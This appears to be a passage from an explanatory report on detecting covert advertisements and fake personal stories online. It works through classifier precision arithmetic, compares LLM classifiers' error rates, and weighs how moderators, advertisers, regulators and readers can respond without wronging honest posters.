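### How many flags are right

Even with a small false positive rate, most of the posts a classifier flags can be honest. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are covert advertisements. A text classifier catches 90% of the advertisements and wrongly flags 5% of the honest posts. It therefore flags 9,000 advertisements and 49,500 honest posts. Its precision is 9,000 ÷ 58,500, or about 15%, so more than five of every six flagged posts are honest.

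The platform then checks the accounts behind those 58,500 posts. This check catches 80% of advertisements and wrongly flags 2% of honest posts, and its errors are independent of the text classifier's. It flags 7,200 of the 9,000 advertisements and 990 of the 49,500 honest posts.

| | Covert advertisements | Honest posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 | – |
| Flagged by the text classifier | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
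| Flagged by the account check as well | 7,200 | 990 | 88% |

Precision rises from 15% to 88%, at the price of missing 2,800 of the 10,000 advertisements.

Combining the two tests works only if their mistakes are independent. An enthusiastic customer who names the same brand in every comment may set off the text classifier because her comments sound like advertisements, and the account check because she keeps returning to one product. In the worst case, the text classifier also flags everything the account check flags. The account check flags 8,000 advertisements (80% of 10,000) and 19,800 honest posts (2% of 990,000). Both tests would then flag all 27,800, and the precision would be 29%, the same as with the account check alone.

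Different classifiers can make the same mistakes. Heineking and colleagues compared the advertisements that each of their classifiers missed. The two most similar classifiers both missed an average of 45% of the advertisements that at least one of them missed. Given how many each missed, this figure would have been about 10% if their mistakes had been unrelated. The comparison didn't cover false accusations, but similar classifiers probably share those too. Agreement between two classifiers that read the same caption is therefore weaker evidence than one classifier's result combined with an affiliate link.

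Adding an AI-text detector helps less than it seems to. If a real patient asks a chatbot to polish a grateful post about her app, the post may look both machine-written and promotional, so one innocent decision could trigger both flags.

The same arithmetic changes how the published scores look. The table estimates how often each classifier wrongly flagged honest posts in its own test, and what its precision would be if only 1% of posts were advertisements and its error rates stayed the same.

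| Classifier and material | Share of advertisements in the test | Precision in the test | Honest items wrongly flagged | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RedNote posts | 12% | 46% | 13% | 6% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B, RedNote posts | 12% | 78% | 3% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Instagram posts | 63% | 92% | 14% | 6% |
| Best classifier in Heineking and colleagues, chatbot answers | 31% | 99.5% | 0.2% | 82% |

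Gemini and GPT-4o wrongly flagged honest posts about equally often. Gemini scored 92% on Instagram and GPT-4o 46% on RedNote because Gemini's test contained far more advertisements. On a real platform, both might do better than the figures in the last column, because most ordinary posts don't mention a product and are easier to clear than the ones in these tests.

The 1% is also an assumption. If 20% of a forum's posts about peptides were planted, the text classifier in the example would flag 180 advertisements and 40 honest posts out of every 1,000, a precision of 82%. Moderators can get higher precision by running a classifier only where planted stories are common, such as on posts that name a product already under suspicion.

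### Choosing what to do

The right amount of evidence depends on what happens if the accusation is wrong.

| Action | Evidence that would justify it | Harm if the poster is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the poster privately | A specific reason for doubt | Small, if the question is polite |
| Report to the FTC | Specific facts that point to a seller | Usually small, because staff can check before acting |
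| Remove the post | A clear breach of the rules, or independent clues that agree | Loss of the story and of the replies to it |
| Add an ad label | A known connection to a seller | Every reader learns, wrongly, that she was paid |
| Accuse publicly | Documents or an admission, and a chance to reply | Severe and hard to undo |

Putting a "paid partnership" label on an honest woman's story about her illness accuses her on the story itself, even though a label looks like the mildest response. A platform should impose one only when it knows of a connection to a sponsor, for example from an affiliate link or its own advertising records. It can ask the poster to declare a partnership on less evidence, as TikTok did when it told Moore to do so after Janie had thanked a sponsor.

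Moderators can often justify removing a post without proving who paid for it. If a forum bans promotion or copied posts, ten copies of one story are enough. If the case rests on a classifier, they have to weigh the harm of removing honest stories against the harm of leaving advertisements up. If a moderator thinks the first does five times as much harm as the second, removing flagged posts makes sense only if correct flags outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one. In the example, the text classifier gives 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so it falls far short. Adding an independent account check gives 7,200 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, or about seven to one, which is enough. A moderator of a support group for abused women might put the harm at fifty times, and would then need a person to look at every post.

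Reporting a post to the FTC takes less proof than removing it, because the agency can obtain records that outsiders lack. The report should name the seller if possible, include the saved posts, and separate what the person reporting saw from what they suspect. Consumer complaints helped prompt the FTC's first warning letters under the review rule. But the agency doesn't settle individual complaints and may never act on one. In other countries, the national consumer authority or advertising regulator handles these reports.

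Publicly accusing a company requires the most evidence. Foundation's *This Reddit Watchdog Lasted 30 Days But Changed Everything*, an article from a marketing firm, describes a forum that a Reddit moderator opened in February 2026 to name companies that used fake accounts. The moderator wrote a post about each company and shared it widely until it appeared in Google results next to professional reviews, where shoppers could learn what the company had hidden. But if one person decides who is guilty and the accusation appears in search results, a mistake is hard to correct. A company could also exploit such a forum, or a brand filter, by posting clumsy praise for a rival and waiting for someone to notice. So even solid evidence that a campaign is fake doesn't prove that the company it praises ran it. The developer who found the Reddit posts about office software was right not to accuse the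 maker.

#### When the story is true

Suppose a woman really hid her injections from her sister, opened a new account to write about it, and mentioned the app because she uses it. A classifier flags her post, and a commenter replies that she is a bot selling an app. To clear her name, she would have to show strangers a prescription or her sister's message, exposing the secret she opened the account to protect. If she deleted the post instead, the commenter would take that as proof. Other people with the same secret might read the exchange and decide to keep quiet.

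When her essay about losing custody of her son drew accusations of AI use, Kate Gilgan could answer under her own name and in an interview. An anonymous poster can't do that without giving up her anonymity. Accusers also have little to lose, since they seldom find out when they were wrong.

A moderator can protect an honest poster by asking her privately whether she has any connection with the company. She can answer without proving anything about her illness or her family. A paid narrator may lie, but asking is easy, and a false denial could become useful evidence if a contract turns up later. If there is still doubt, the moderator can hide the brand name and leave the story, which defeats the purpose of an advertisement with almost no loss to an honest poster.

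Investigators who publish should focus on the company. A professional creator who performed dozens of made-up betrayal stories is also a fair subject for reporting, but a customer who accepted a free month and forgot to mention it probably isn't.

#### Who can act

Platforms can act fastest and most effectively because only they can see data such as which accounts share a device, a connection or a payment method. They can remove a whole network at once, which matters because marketers already expect to lose some posts. Shanzila Ahmed, who sells visibility in chatbot answers, told Bloomberg that her company has to keep producing new posts so that something remains to cite when Reddit removes the old ones. Some of her clients, she said, had gained citations by creating and moderating their own forums, so a complaint to the moderators there would go to the seller.

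Forums can make honest promotion easier as well as punish deception. ReddVisible reports that moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum, found four accounts that record labels were secretly running to promote their artists. The moderators then set up a verification scheme that lets labels take part openly, and dozens have signed up. This suits companies that can advertise under their own name, but it would not attract a seller whose advertisement depends on an invented personal story. A blanket ban, like the one on peptide posts in r/biohackers, stops that seller but also prevents patients from posting about the subject.

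Advertisers can stop a campaign with one email and can find out more about it than any outsider. A company that learns of a suspicious story can ask its agency who the narrator is, whether she used the product and what she was paid. If the agency can't answer, the company should have the post taken down and check the agency's other work. It should also keep the records, because deleting them after a complaint would make its position much worse.

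Regulators are slow, but they can get documents and impose penalties, so they are the best recourse when a seller keeps opening new accounts. But they will pursue only a few cases. The journalist Katie Notopoulos, who used to cover celebrity endorsements, told the Columbia Journalism Review that following every influencer's disclosures would be like reporting on "every car in New York City that had a parking violation".

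Readers can check an account's other posts, report a story through the platform's own form, and refuse to buy anything because of it. Some gather on Reddit to scrutinise influencers. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they seldom uncover new facts, but they find old statements that contradict new ones. This is useful against a public figure who sells things for a living, but it is a bad way to treat a stranger with one post about her debts. A reader who doubts her can scroll on or, if she has asked for advice, give it without recommending or buying the app she mentions.
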